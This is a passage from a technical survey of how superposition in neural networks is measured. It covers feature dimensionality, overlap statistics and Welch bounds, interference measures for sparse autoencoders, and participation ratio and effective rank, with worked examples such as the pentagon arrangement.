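The plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts $WW^{\top}$ within the subspace that the feature directions span. The $\ell_i$ are the diagonal entries of $W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}W$. This matrix is a projection onto a space with as many dimensions as the rank of $W$, and the diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto. So

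$$\sum_i D_i \le \sum_i \ell_i = \mathrm{rank}(W) \le m$$

Both $D_i$ and $\ell_i$ depend only on $W$, so the bound holds even when the network's features are correlated. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves the step $D_i \le \ell_i$ directly from the weights, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The total equals the rank when every nonzero $w_i$ is an eigenvector of $WW^{\top}$, meaning that multiplying it by this matrix only rescales it by a factor $\lambda$. Geometrically, the features must fall into groups that lie in perpendicular subspaces, and the squared projections of a group's features onto any line in its subspace must add up to that group's $\lambda$. The pentagon is a single group with $\lambda = 2.5$. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two groups, where "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane and "heads" and "tails"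 form an antipodal pair on a third axis. With unit lengths, $\lambda$ is 1.5 for the triangle and 2 for the pair.

Within such a group, $D_i = \lVert w_i \rVert^2/\lambda$, so longer directions get larger shares. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any list of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to $m$ is achievable, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 in a plane.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models on 1,024 equally important features, with widths from 16 to 512 and sparsity from 0 to 99%, and the total was close to the limit of $m$ throughout. They did not check this in other kinds of models. For the narrow networks, the result is weak evidence that training did anything, because random directions of equal length already give an average share of about $m/(m + d - 1)$, which makes a total of 15.8 at width 16. At width 512 the random total is only about 342, so a total near 512 does reflect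 an arrangement that training produced.

### Totals below the number of dimensions

A layer can use all its dimensions and still have a total below $m$. For example, two unit directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart, have an inner product of 1/2, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, for a total of 1.6. There are as many dimensions as features, and a linear decoder can recover both values exactly by inverting $W$. The missing 0.4 comes from the interference when each feature is read along its own direction instead of a better one, not from spare room for another feature.

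The gap can be much larger. A hundred directions bunched tightly around one line have a total dimensionality only slightly above 1, even if they are linearly independent. A low total may therefore mean either that the layer has unused dimensions or that the features cluster in part of the space. The rank of $W$ helps distinguish the two.

Scherlis and colleagues propose an alternative capacity that avoids the problem. They stretch the space until the feature directions spread evenly, then take each direction's new squared length. This gives $\ell_i$, whose total always equals the rank, so the two directions at 60 degrees get 1 each. They suspected that this capacity corresponds to using the best linear decoder but had not checked the mathematics. The calculation above confirms it for uncorrelated features of equal variance.

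This version also has a drawback. It gives two features in a plane 1 each when their directions are one degree apart, but 1/2 each when the directions coincide. The original $D_i$ is near 1/2 in both cases, which seems more useful for a real network, where a little noise would make two such features almost impossible to tell apart.

### Short directions and a missing unit vector

Because $D_i$ ignores overall scale, it can give a high score to a feature that the layer barely represents. Take the directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 10^{-6})$. They are orthogonal, so $D_2 = 10^{-12}/10^{-12} = 1$, the same as $D_1$. Before the bias and ReLU, however, the toy model's decoder would output feature 2 at a trillionth of its true value. Reports of $D_i$ should therefore include the lengths $\|w_i\|$.

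This seldom happens in a crowded layer. If other directions of ordinary length cover the whole space, a very short direction has a tiny numerator but a much larger denominator, so $D_i$ is close to 0. The problem arises mainly when the layer has dimensions that no other feature uses.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, warns of a wider blind spot, but the example depends on a change to the formula. The audit prints $w_i$ in the denominator where Elhage and colleagues have the unit vector $\hat{w}_i$, and then considers this matrix:

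$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 10^{-6} \\ 0 & 1 & 10^{-6} \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared length of the third direction is $2 \times 10^{-12}$. Its inner products with the other two directions are both $10^{-6}$, so the printed denominator is $10^{-12} + 10^{-12}$ plus a negligible term, and the ratio is about 1. Bal concludes that a negligible feature can get the maximum score. With the original formula, $\hat{w}_3 = (0.707, 0.707)$ and the denominator is $0.5 + 0.5 + 2 \times 10^{-12}$, or about 1. This gives $D_3 \approx 2 \times 10^{-12}$, so the third feature correctly gets almost no share of a dimension. The printed formula gives each of the three features a score of about 1, and their total of about 3 exceeds the rank bound of 2 for directions in a plane.

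Leaving out the unit vector divides $D_i$ by $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$, so an isolated direction of length 0.1 would score 100. The two versions agree for directions of length one, so Bal's tests on orthonormal features and unit-length antipodal pairs could not detect the difference.

Bal's experimental results also appear to come from the printed formula. The audit trained toy models with 20 dimensions and up to 160 features, and called a feature "dedicated" if it scored above 0.9. When every feature was always active, all 160 counted as dedicated. Their scores would then add up to more than 144, but the limit is 20. The printed formula explains this result. A network trained on such data stores 20 arbitrary combinations of the features, which makes $WW^{\top}$ close to the identity matrix. The printed denominator then roughly equals $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$, so every feature scores about 1. The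 original formula gives an average share of 20/160, or 0.125.

At 99% sparsity the error makes the scores too low instead of too high. All 160 features scored about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 that Bal used to flag features the network might have dropped. But their average squared length was 1.40, so Bal concluded that the network did represent them, in a regime of "diffuse sharing". Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives an original $D_i$ of about 0.11, which is above the cut-off. The total is then about 18 out of 20, roughly the same as for 160 random directions. Bal's advice to check the lengths is still good, and it led to the right conclusion about these features, but the original formula would not have flagged them in the first place.

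The audit also found that undertrained networks can appear to use superposition. In networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, 82% of features counted as superposed at 99% sparsity after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Twenty random directions in 20 dimensions have an average $D_i$ of about 0.51, so a value near 1/2 does not by itself show that a feature is part of an antipodal pair.

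### How training divides the dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues also built a network in which the shares fully determine the cost of interference. It has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, using only $m$ neurons, each of which squares its input. The weight $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the part of the average error that comes from interference is

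$$2\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^4 \left(\frac{1}{D_i} - 1\right)$$

Giving a feature a larger share always reduces its term, so the best solution uses the whole total of $m$. It divides this total so that a little more capacity would reduce the error equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Some features are important enough to get a whole dimension, and others get none.

For example, a model might have three dimensions for six features, each active on about 14% of inputs with values spread evenly around zero. Five of the features are equally important. Scherlis and colleagues derive formulas that give the sixth half a dimension if it is as important as the others, a whole dimension if it is at least twice as important, and nothing if it is at most a quarter as important. If each feature is active on 60% of inputs or more, sharing dimensions has no benefit, and the most important features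 get a dimension each.

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, $D_i$ stays close to 1/2 over a wide range of importance and sparsity, because antipodal pairs work well with a ReLU. When five features are arranged as a pentagon and one becomes active more often, the other directions move away from it, leaving it more room. If that feature instead becomes rare enough, the network stops representing it and arranges the remaining four as two antipodal pairs.

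### Recovery, use and generalization

How often features are active can affect $D_i$ by changing the weights learned in training, but the formula does not include it. For fixed weights, each feature in an antipodal pair has $D_i = 1/2$, whether the features are rare enough for a ReLU decoder to recover them or so common that it often fails.

Squaring the inner products also discards their signs. In Tom McGrath's example, two features that share one dimension and point in nearly the same direction can't be read reliably, yet each gets 1/2, the same as in an antipodal pair. When features are correlated, $D_i$ can also understate how well they can be recovered. Five features arranged in a pentagon each score 0.4 even when they are correlated closely enough for a linear decoder to recover all of them exactly.

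$D_i$ also does not depend on what the rest of the network does with a feature. It is calculated from the directions along which the layer writes feature values, so removing every later weight that reads a feature would not change its $D_i$. Shi and colleagues therefore treat it as a geometric statistic that does not establish that a feature is accurately recovered or causally used.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested whether the distribution of $D_i$ indicates that a network has learned something that generalizes to new data. They trained four-layer networks, 2,000 neurons wide, on functions built from products of a few inputs. Some networks received the true labels and others received randomly shuffled ones, which leave no rule to learn.

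With 20,000 training examples, the network with true labels had a test loss of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, against 6.4 for the one with shuffled labels. In the first layer, only the network with true labels had the desired pattern, with most values of $D_i$ near zero and a few larger ones for the important features. In the final layer, the network with shuffled labels had mostly zeros and a few larger values, while the network with true labels had a diffuse spread, so someone judging by that layer would pick the wrong network. Rescaling the networks' output during training could also change the distribution of $D_i$ considerably.

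This evidence comes from one kind of network and one family of tasks. Göring and colleagues also had to adapt the measure, which was designed for autoencoders, because there is no standard way to apply it to an ordinary feedforward network. They used the layer's weight vectors as feature directions, but in the deeper layers nobody knows which features those vectors correspond to, if any. They still consider $D_i$ useful for measuring superposition, but not for judging whether the features are good.

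## Overlap and interference between feature directions

Feature dimensionality converts each row of the Gram matrix into one feature's share of a dimension. Several other measures summarize the matrix more directly, by the size of its off-diagonal entries. Each off-diagonal entry is the overlap between two feature directions, which determines how much the two features interfere under the simplest decoder.

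Researchers usually rescale every direction to length one first, so that overlaps lie between −1 and 1. Without rescaling, five trained directions of length 1.20 that form a regular pentagon would have overlaps of 0.45 and −1.17 instead of 0.309 and −0.809. But rescaling also makes a direction of length 0.001 count as much as any other, so researchers must first remove features the network has dropped.

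### Four summaries of the same table

For $d$ directions of length one, the usual summaries are

- coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring sign: $\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j|$
- mean squared overlap, the average over all pairs: $q = \frac{1}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$
- summed squared overlap, one number per feature: $s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$
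- mean largest overlap, which finds each feature's closest neighbour and averages over features: $\rho = \frac{1}{d} \sum_i \max_{j \neq i} |w_i \cdot w_j|$

In the pentagon, every feature has two overlaps of 0.309 and two of −0.809. The squared overlaps for each feature sum to 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 1.5, or 7.5 across all five features. Dividing by the 20 ordered pairs gives a mean squared overlap of 0.375. Coherence and mean largest overlap are both 0.81, because the largest overlap in absolute value is the same for every feature.

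For directions of length one, the summed squared overlap $s_i$ contains the same information as feature dimensionality, since $D_i = 1/(1 + s_i)$. The other three behave differently as features are added.

### The best packing and a random one

An overlap of 0.81 sounds large, but five directions in a plane have to overlap somewhere. The Welch bound gives a lower limit. The Gram matrix has $d$ ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero because the directions span at most $m$ dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries. That sum is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal, which makes it at least $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal leaves

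$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

Dividing by the number of pairs gives a lower limit on the mean squared overlap. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the mean, so

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

The pentagon exactly meets the lower limit on the total, which is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Its largest overlap is 0.81, well above the lower limit of 0.61. No other five lines in a plane have a smaller largest overlap, because the lines through the pentagon's directions are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart. Liu and colleagues note that directions can reach the Welch bound only if $d \le m(m+1)/2$, which allows at most three in a plane. The equilateral triangle reaches it, with overlaps of exactly one half.

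A set of feature directions can have the smallest possible total squared overlap even if some of the directions are identical. For four directions in a plane, the minimum is 4. Two directions along one axis and two along the perpendicular axis reach this minimum, although the features in each pair cannot be told apart. Four lines spaced 45 degrees apart also reach it, so the two arrangements have the same mean squared overlap. Coherence, the largest absolute overlap between any two directions, is 1 for the first arrangement and 0.71 for the second.

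Higher powers of the overlaps also distinguish the duplicated directions from the evenly spaced ones, because they give large overlaps more weight. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) lists a family of Welch bounds for such powers. For directions in a plane, the lower bound on the average fourth power of all Gram matrix entries, including the diagonal, is 1/3. The average is 0.5 for the duplicated directions and 0.375 for the evenly spaced ones.

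The other baseline is a set of random directions. The $m$ squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so the squared overlap between a random direction and any fixed one averages $1/m$, however many random directions there are. In a plane this average is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the pentagon.

Coherence is useful mainly for worst-case guarantees. If at most $k$ features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the false signal in any reading is at most $k\mu$. But when there are at least twice as many features as dimensions, the Welch bound keeps $\mu$ above $1/\sqrt{2m}$. Shi and colleagues point out that this argument can therefore guarantee a false signal below $\varepsilon$ only when the width $m$ is at least of order $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. For 34 active features and a limit of one half, the guarantee requires about 2,300 dimensions, even if the directions overlap as little as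 the bound allows.

### Welch-normalized overlap

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, combine the two yardsticks into one score. Graph neural networks process data made of linked nodes, such as molecules, but the score applies to any set of directions. Let $q_{\min}$ be the Welch limit on the mean squared overlap, or zero if there are no more features than dimensions. Their formula rearranges to

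$$\mathrm{WNO} = \frac{q - q_{\min}}{1/m - q_{\min}}$$

A score of 0 means the mean squared overlap is as small as possible, 1 means it is the same as for random directions, and a score above 1 means it is larger. The pentagon scores 0. Two directions in a plane at 60 degrees have $q = 0.25$ and $q_{\min} = 0$, so they score 0.5.

In practice, Pertl and colleagues replace $m$ with an estimate of how many dimensions the features use. This can change the score substantially. For example, suppose three features form an equilateral triangle in a plane inside a ten-dimensional layer. They score 2.5 when measured against all ten dimensions, which is much worse than random because they could have been orthogonal. Within the plane, they score 0. This second score describes how well the features share the plane, but does not reflect the eight empty dimensions.

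Because the score uses the mean squared overlap, the four duplicated directions also get a perfect 0. The score becomes hard to interpret when features greatly outnumber dimensions, since the best packing and a random one then have almost the same mean squared overlap. The difference between the two is the score's denominator, $(d-1)/(d(m-1))$, which shrinks as $m$ grows. A mean squared overlap 10% above random gives a score of 1.4 for five features in a plane, 3.1 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 43,000 for a billion features in 2,304 dimensions. Pertl and colleagues used the score on small sets, such as 16 classes, where this problem is much smaller.

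### Low overlap does not mean few features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use the mean largest overlap to measure superposition in synthetic data for testing SAEs. Their standard dataset has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension, and a mean largest overlap of about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would have a similar amount of superposition in a space with 2,304 dimensions, the width of the small language model Gemma 2 2B. That is over 400,000 features per dimension.

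The estimate comes from an appendix that treats the directions as random. For one pair of random directions, the squared overlap follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(m-1)/2$. If $F$ is its cumulative distribution function, the probability that a feature's overlaps with all $d-1$ others stay below $x$ is

$$F(x^2)^{\,d-1}$$

This formula gives an average largest overlap of 0.15 for the benchmark and 0.13 for a billion features in 2,304 dimensions, so the estimate is about right. But raising the average from 0.13 to 0.15 at that width would take close to a trillion features, which makes the score nearly useless for inferring the number of features.

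The appendix's simplified formula, $\sqrt{\ln d / m}$, lacks a factor of 2 inside the square root, so it gives 0.11 for the benchmark instead of 0.16. The appendix is also wrong to say that the best possible arrangement would score about the same as a random one for numbers of features like the benchmark's. Mathematicians can construct 16 sets of 1,024 perpendicular directions in 1,024 dimensions so that any two directions from different sets overlap by exactly 1/32. These 16,384 directions have a mean largest overlap of 0.031, while the same number of random directions would score about 0.13. A low score is therefore even weaker evidence of few features than the appendix implies.

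The table compares the pentagon with random directions at the two larger sizes.

| | Pentagon | 16,384 features, 768 dimensions | A billion features, 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 2.5 | 21 | 434,000 |
| Coherence | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Mean largest overlap | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.375 | 0.0013 | 0.0004 |
| Average summed squared overlap | 1.5 | 21 | 434,000 |

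Coherence, mean largest overlap and mean squared overlap all rank the three cases backwards, because they depend mostly on the width $m$. Only the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others grows in proportion to their number. Liu and colleagues found a mean squared overlap near $1/m$ among the token directions of several language models, but for the same reason we cannot infer from this value alone how many features a model has.

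The small overlaps matter for decoding. Suppose $k$ other features are active at equal strength along random directions. The typical false signal in a reading is $\sqrt{k/m}$ times that strength, however many inactive features the layer represents. The benchmark has about 34 features active at a time, which gives 0.21. With 34 active features out of a billion in 2,304 dimensions, it would be 0.12. Individual readings would usually be cleaner in the 2,304-dimensional layer, but far more inactive features could show an unusually large false signal.

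Overlap can be high even when a layer has only a few features. Two feature directions one degree apart have an overlap of nearly 1, including in a layer with a thousand unused dimensions.

For a language model, overlaps are usually calculated from an SAE's dictionary, and they change with the SAE's settings. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on toy data with planted features and varied how many latents could be active per input. The average absolute overlap between latents was lowest when this limit matched the true number of active features. With the wrong limit, the latents mixed correlated features, so they overlapped more.

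Miller and colleagues deliberately changed the overlaps by fine-tuning an SAE with 65,536 latents for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, using a penalty on squared overlaps. They then fine-tuned the language model around it. Stronger penalties reduced overlap, with no significant change in the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. The dictionary width stayed at about 28 latents per dimension throughout.

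Miller and colleagues reduced overlap to make it easier to edit one feature without disturbing others. If we add $\delta$ to the value of feature $j$, the simplest decoder's reading of feature $i$ changes by $\delta(w_i \cdot w_j)$. The squared changes across all the other features add up to $\delta^2 s_j$, or $1.5\,\delta^2$ in the pentagon. They prove a bound on the resulting change in the model's output, and the bound contains the average of this quantity. In one test, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still solved the problem. They report that edits were more isolated with the penalty, though this result is for a model adapted to the new dictionary, not the original Gemma.

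### From overlap to reading error

How much error the overlaps cause depends on the decoder. A linear decoder can read feature $i$ along a direction $v_i$ that differs from $w_i$. Let $V$ be the matrix of these reading directions and $M = V^{\top}W$, so that $M_{ij}$ is the amount that feature $j$ contributes to the reading of feature $i$. A perfect decoder would have ones on the diagonal of $M$ and zeros elsewhere, making it the identity matrix $I$. If the features have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Shi and colleagues give the expected total squared error as

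$$\mathrm{tr}\left((M - I)\,\Sigma\,(M - I)^{\top}\right)$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the expected squared error on one feature.

A tied decoder uses the feature directions, so $V = W$ and $M$ is the Gram matrix. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the error is $\sigma^2$ times the total squared overlap, which is at least $\sigma^2 d(d-m)/m$. An untied decoder can use any $V$, but the rank of $M$ is still at most $m$. The decoder therefore misses at least $d - m$ of the $d$ independent ways in which the features vary, and the error is at least $\sigma^2(d-m)$.

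For the pentagon, the tied error is $7.5\,\sigma^2$ and the best untied error is $3\,\sigma^2$. The tied decoder's readings are so large that it does worse than a decoder that always outputs zero, which has an error of $5\,\sigma^2$. The best untied decoder uses the same five directions, multiplied by 0.4. This shrinks the false signals along with the true ones, and gives the $R^2$ of 0.40 found earlier for the best linear decoder.

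The ratio between the two errors is $d/m$ for any arrangement whose directions are spread as evenly as the pentagon's. At 21 features per dimension, using the total squared overlap to measure the error from interference would overstate the best linear decoder's error by a factor of 21.

Correlations between features also change the error. Suppose the pentagon's five features vary in only two independent patterns, so that their covariance matrix is $\sigma^2$ times the Gram matrix. With the same overlaps, the rescaled decoder's error then falls from $3\,\sigma^2$ to zero, while the tied decoder's rises from $7.5\,\sigma^2$ to $11.25\,\sigma^2$ because its readings are all 2.5 times the true values. Prieto and colleagues describe this interference as proportional to the signal, so it distorts the scale of the readings but adds no noise.

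If the decoder has a ReLU, which sets negative readings to zero, the sign of an overlap also matters. Elimadi identifies positive overlaps as the harmful ones. In the pentagon, negative overlaps account for 6.5 of the total squared overlap of 7.5.

### Which features are active together

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that includes the activity of the features. For two SAE latents with directions $u_i$ and $u_j$ and values $z_i$ and $z_j$, their effective interference is

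$$I_{ij} = (u_i \cdot u_j) \times \pi_{ij} \times M_{ij}$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of inputs on which both latents are active, and $M_{ij}$ is now the average product of their values on those inputs. Two latents that overlap heavily but are never active together have an effective interference of zero. If we treat the pentagon's features as latents that are each independently active 5% of the time, adjacent pairs have an effective interference of 0.0008 and distant pairs −0.0020. If each is active only 1% of the time, both values are 25 times smaller, although the overlaps are the same.

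Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, about 40 of which were active at a time. During training, the squared overlaps across the dictionary rose, while squared effective interference peaked and then fell, so the overlaps alone would have wrongly suggested that interference was still growing. Their explanation is that training pushes apart the latents that are often active together and leaves the rest free to overlap.

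Trained SAEs also showed a difference between tied and untied decoders. When an SAE's encoder directions had to match its dictionary directions, latents that were often active together had nearly orthogonal directions. When the two sets could differ, such latents often had positively overlapping dictionary directions, but each one's encoder direction barely responded to the other. In these untied SAEs, the absolute values of the positive and negative interactions added up to 40 to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed vector.

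Effective interference measures how active latents combine in the reconstruction, so it does not count false readings on inactive features, which are an important kind of error. For example, when only one feature in the pentagon is active, a linear decoder gives each adjacent feature a false reading of 0.309. Costa and Tolooshams say that neither the sign nor the size of effective interference shows whether a representation is good. The latents also may not match the language model's own features.

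### Interference weights

A more direct approach is to remove one interaction from a network and measure whether the network's predictions get better or worse. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the entries of the Gram matrix as connections between features. In the toy autoencoder, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight with which feature $j$ affects the output for feature $i$. The network should copy each feature to its own output, so the diagonal entries are useful, and most of the others are interference weights, which are side effects of fitting the features into too few dimensions.

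Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference weights. The first compares each weight with its ideal value in a network with enough dimensions. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss. They trained pairs of networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful weights were similar in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a second toy model, which computed a more complicated function than copying, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. They describe all of these results as very preliminary.

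In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a one-layer transformer of width 256. They calculated the effective weights between its tokens, positions, about 4,000 learned features and possible outputs, which expanded 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights. The simplest of these run directly from an input token to an output token. Each is the inner product between the direction that the input token writes and the direction that the model reads to score the output token, and so is an entry of $V^{\top}W$. Studying these weights doesn't require estimating any features, because the tokens are known.

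For the input token "IN", the largest such weight favours "utions" as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. It has very little effect, though, because other parts of the model override it. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changes the output probabilities, and this one scored about a thousand times lower than the most influential weights from "IN". Other large weights were useful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the pieces that make up Chinese characters.

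Removing the 70% of weights with the least influence raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of about 3.3. Removing weights by size instead raised the loss much more at every fraction removed. Nearly all of the most influential weights were helpful, and the most helpful had at least ten times the influence of any harmful one. But in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average effect on the model's performance, so nearly half of the 331 million weights cannot be dismissed as interference.

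These measurements come closest to showing how much superposition harms a network's performance, but they take a lot of compute. Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens of text to estimate the average effect on the loss for a sample of weights in a tiny model, and they say the method does not scale well to large models.

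## Participation ratio and effective rank

To compute overlap statistics, researchers need the feature directions, which nobody knows for a real language model. But they can record the activations for any input and measure how many dimensions those activations occupy without identifying any features. The usual measures are participation ratio and effective rank, which belong to a family of formulas called effective numbers.

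### Effective numbers

Ecologists who count the species in a forest have to decide how much a species with two surviving trees should add to the total. An effective number answers this by giving the number of equally large parts that would be as evenly spread as the unequal parts observed. If the parts are fractions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that add up to 1, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$$N_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

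The order determines how much weight the large parts get. At $q = 0$, every nonzero part counts as one. At $q = 1$ the exponent is undefined, but as $q$ approaches 1 the formula approaches $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, the exponential of the Shannon entropy. At $q = 2$ it becomes $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. For the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the three orders give

- $N_0 = 4$
- $N_1 = 2^{1.75} = 3.36$
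- $N_2 = 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0156) = 2.91$

If $k$ parts are equal and the rest are zero, every order gives $k$.

With real data, different orders can give very different results. In the tutorial *Effective Dimensionality*, Del Giudice (2020) analysed questionnaire scores for 617,180 Americans on 30 personality traits. The effective dimensionality was 17.5 at order 1, 10.8 at order 2, and 4.4 in the limit of infinite order, where only the largest part matters.

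### Dimensions occupied by the activations

To apply this to a layer, we need parts that describe how its activations vary. The covariance matrix of the activations is an $m \times m$ table that shows how each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. The participation ratio is the Hill number of order 2 with $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$:

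$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Guo and colleagues used the same formula on squared feature lengths, but here it counts dimensions, not features.

Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, applied the participation ratio to recordings from monkeys' brains. They found that for many kinds of spectrum, it roughly equals the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance. While the monkeys reached for eight targets, the average activity of 109 neurons in one animal had a participation ratio of 7.1, and that of 42 neurons in the other had 4.6. They proved that the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the activity limited these values to 10.5 and 8.6, however many similar neurons they recorded. A low participation ratio in a network's layer may therefore reflect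 the inputs rather than the layer itself. For example, a language model tested only on weather reports might use few of its dimensions.

Effective rank comes from signal processing. The rank of a matrix is always a whole number, so methods that improve a solution in small steps cannot minimize it directly. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), replaced it with a continuous quantity. They take the singular values $\sigma_k$ of a matrix, divide each by their sum to get $p_k$, and compute

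$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

The effective rank is the Hill number of order 1. Roy and Vetterli proved that it never exceeds the ordinary rank and equals it only when all the nonzero singular values are the same.

The effective rank depends on whether it is computed from the covariance matrix or the activation matrix. If each row of the activation matrix is one activation vector with the average subtracted, the matrix's singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, which raises the effective rank. For a layer with covariance eigenvalues 4 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.47, and the effective rank is 1.65 from the covariance matrix and 1.89 from the activation matrix.

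Some researchers first rescale every variable to the same variance, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix. Del Giudice recommends this when the variables have arbitrary units, but for a layer it makes the result depend on the choice of axes. If two uncorrelated neurons have variances 4 and 1, rescaling them raises the participation ratio from 1.47 to 2. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before rescaling, the ratio stays at 1.47. The covariance matrix gives 1.47 in both cases.

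### Too few inputs lower the count

Both measures are too low when they come from a small sample of inputs. By chance, the sample varies more in some directions than in others, so the spectrum looks more uneven than it really is. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate formula for the size of this error in the participation ratio. For $n$ inputs to a layer whose neurons are all observed, it reduces to

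$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

The approximation assumes that $n$ and the true participation ratio are large and that the centred activation vectors have similar lengths. If the true participation ratio is 1,000, the estimate is about 91 from 100 inputs, 500 from 1,000 inputs and 909 from 10,000 inputs. Brain recordings capture only some of the neurons, which adds a third term, one divided by the number of neurons recorded.

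The error arises mainly in the denominator. The sum $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ equals the average squared inner product between the centred activation vectors of two inputs, over all pairs of inputs. These pairs include each input paired with itself, which gives a large inner product however many dimensions the layer uses. Self-pairs make up $1/n$ of the total, so they matter most in small samples. Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by averaging only over pairs of distinct inputs, with further terms to account for centring. On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

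They also tested the corrected estimate on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 dimensions per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. One test used only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. Because 48 centred vectors can span at most 47 dimensions, the uncorrected participation ratio could not have exceeded 47 in any layer. It was much too low, although it still showed the general rise towards the middle layers and the fall after them. The corrected estimate also revealed smaller differences between layers.

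### Why spectral counts cannot detect superposition

Even with unlimited data, the participation ratio and the effective rank of a layer with $m$ dimensions are at most $m$. Both are Hill numbers computed from the eigenvalues of the layer's covariance matrix, and a Hill number cannot exceed the number of nonzero values it is computed from, which here is at most $m$. A layer in superposition represents more than $m$ features, so neither measure can count them all.

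In the pentagon, suppose the five features are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

$$\sigma^2 WW^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5\,\sigma^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5\,\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two eigenvalues are equal, so the count is 2 at every order. Two orthogonal features with variance $\sigma^2$ each also give a count of 2. The pentagon has 2.5 times as much total variance, but the formulas divide that out. Using the total variance wouldn't reveal the pentagon's five features either, because two orthogonal features with variance $2.5\,\sigma^2$ each would produce the same covariance matrix.

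One might hope to infer the number of features from how close the count is to its ceiling. If the features are uncorrelated, with equal variances and directions of length one, the participation ratio depends only on their number and their mean squared overlap $q$ (here the overlap statistic, not the Hill order). The eigenvalue sums behind the Welch bound give

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{d^2}{d + d(d-1)q} = \frac{d}{1 + (d-1)q}$$

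For random directions, $q$ is about $1/m$. In a layer with 768 dimensions, 768 random directions would give a participation ratio of about 384, 16,384 would give about 734, and a billion would give almost exactly 768. But 768 orthogonal features would also give 768, so a participation ratio near 768 could mean either no superposition or a huge amount.

Adding a feature can lower the participation ratio. Two orthogonal features of equal variance have a participation ratio of 2. If we add a third feature pointing opposite to the first, the variance along that axis doubles. The eigenvalues are then in the ratio 2 to 1, and the participation ratio falls to 1.8.

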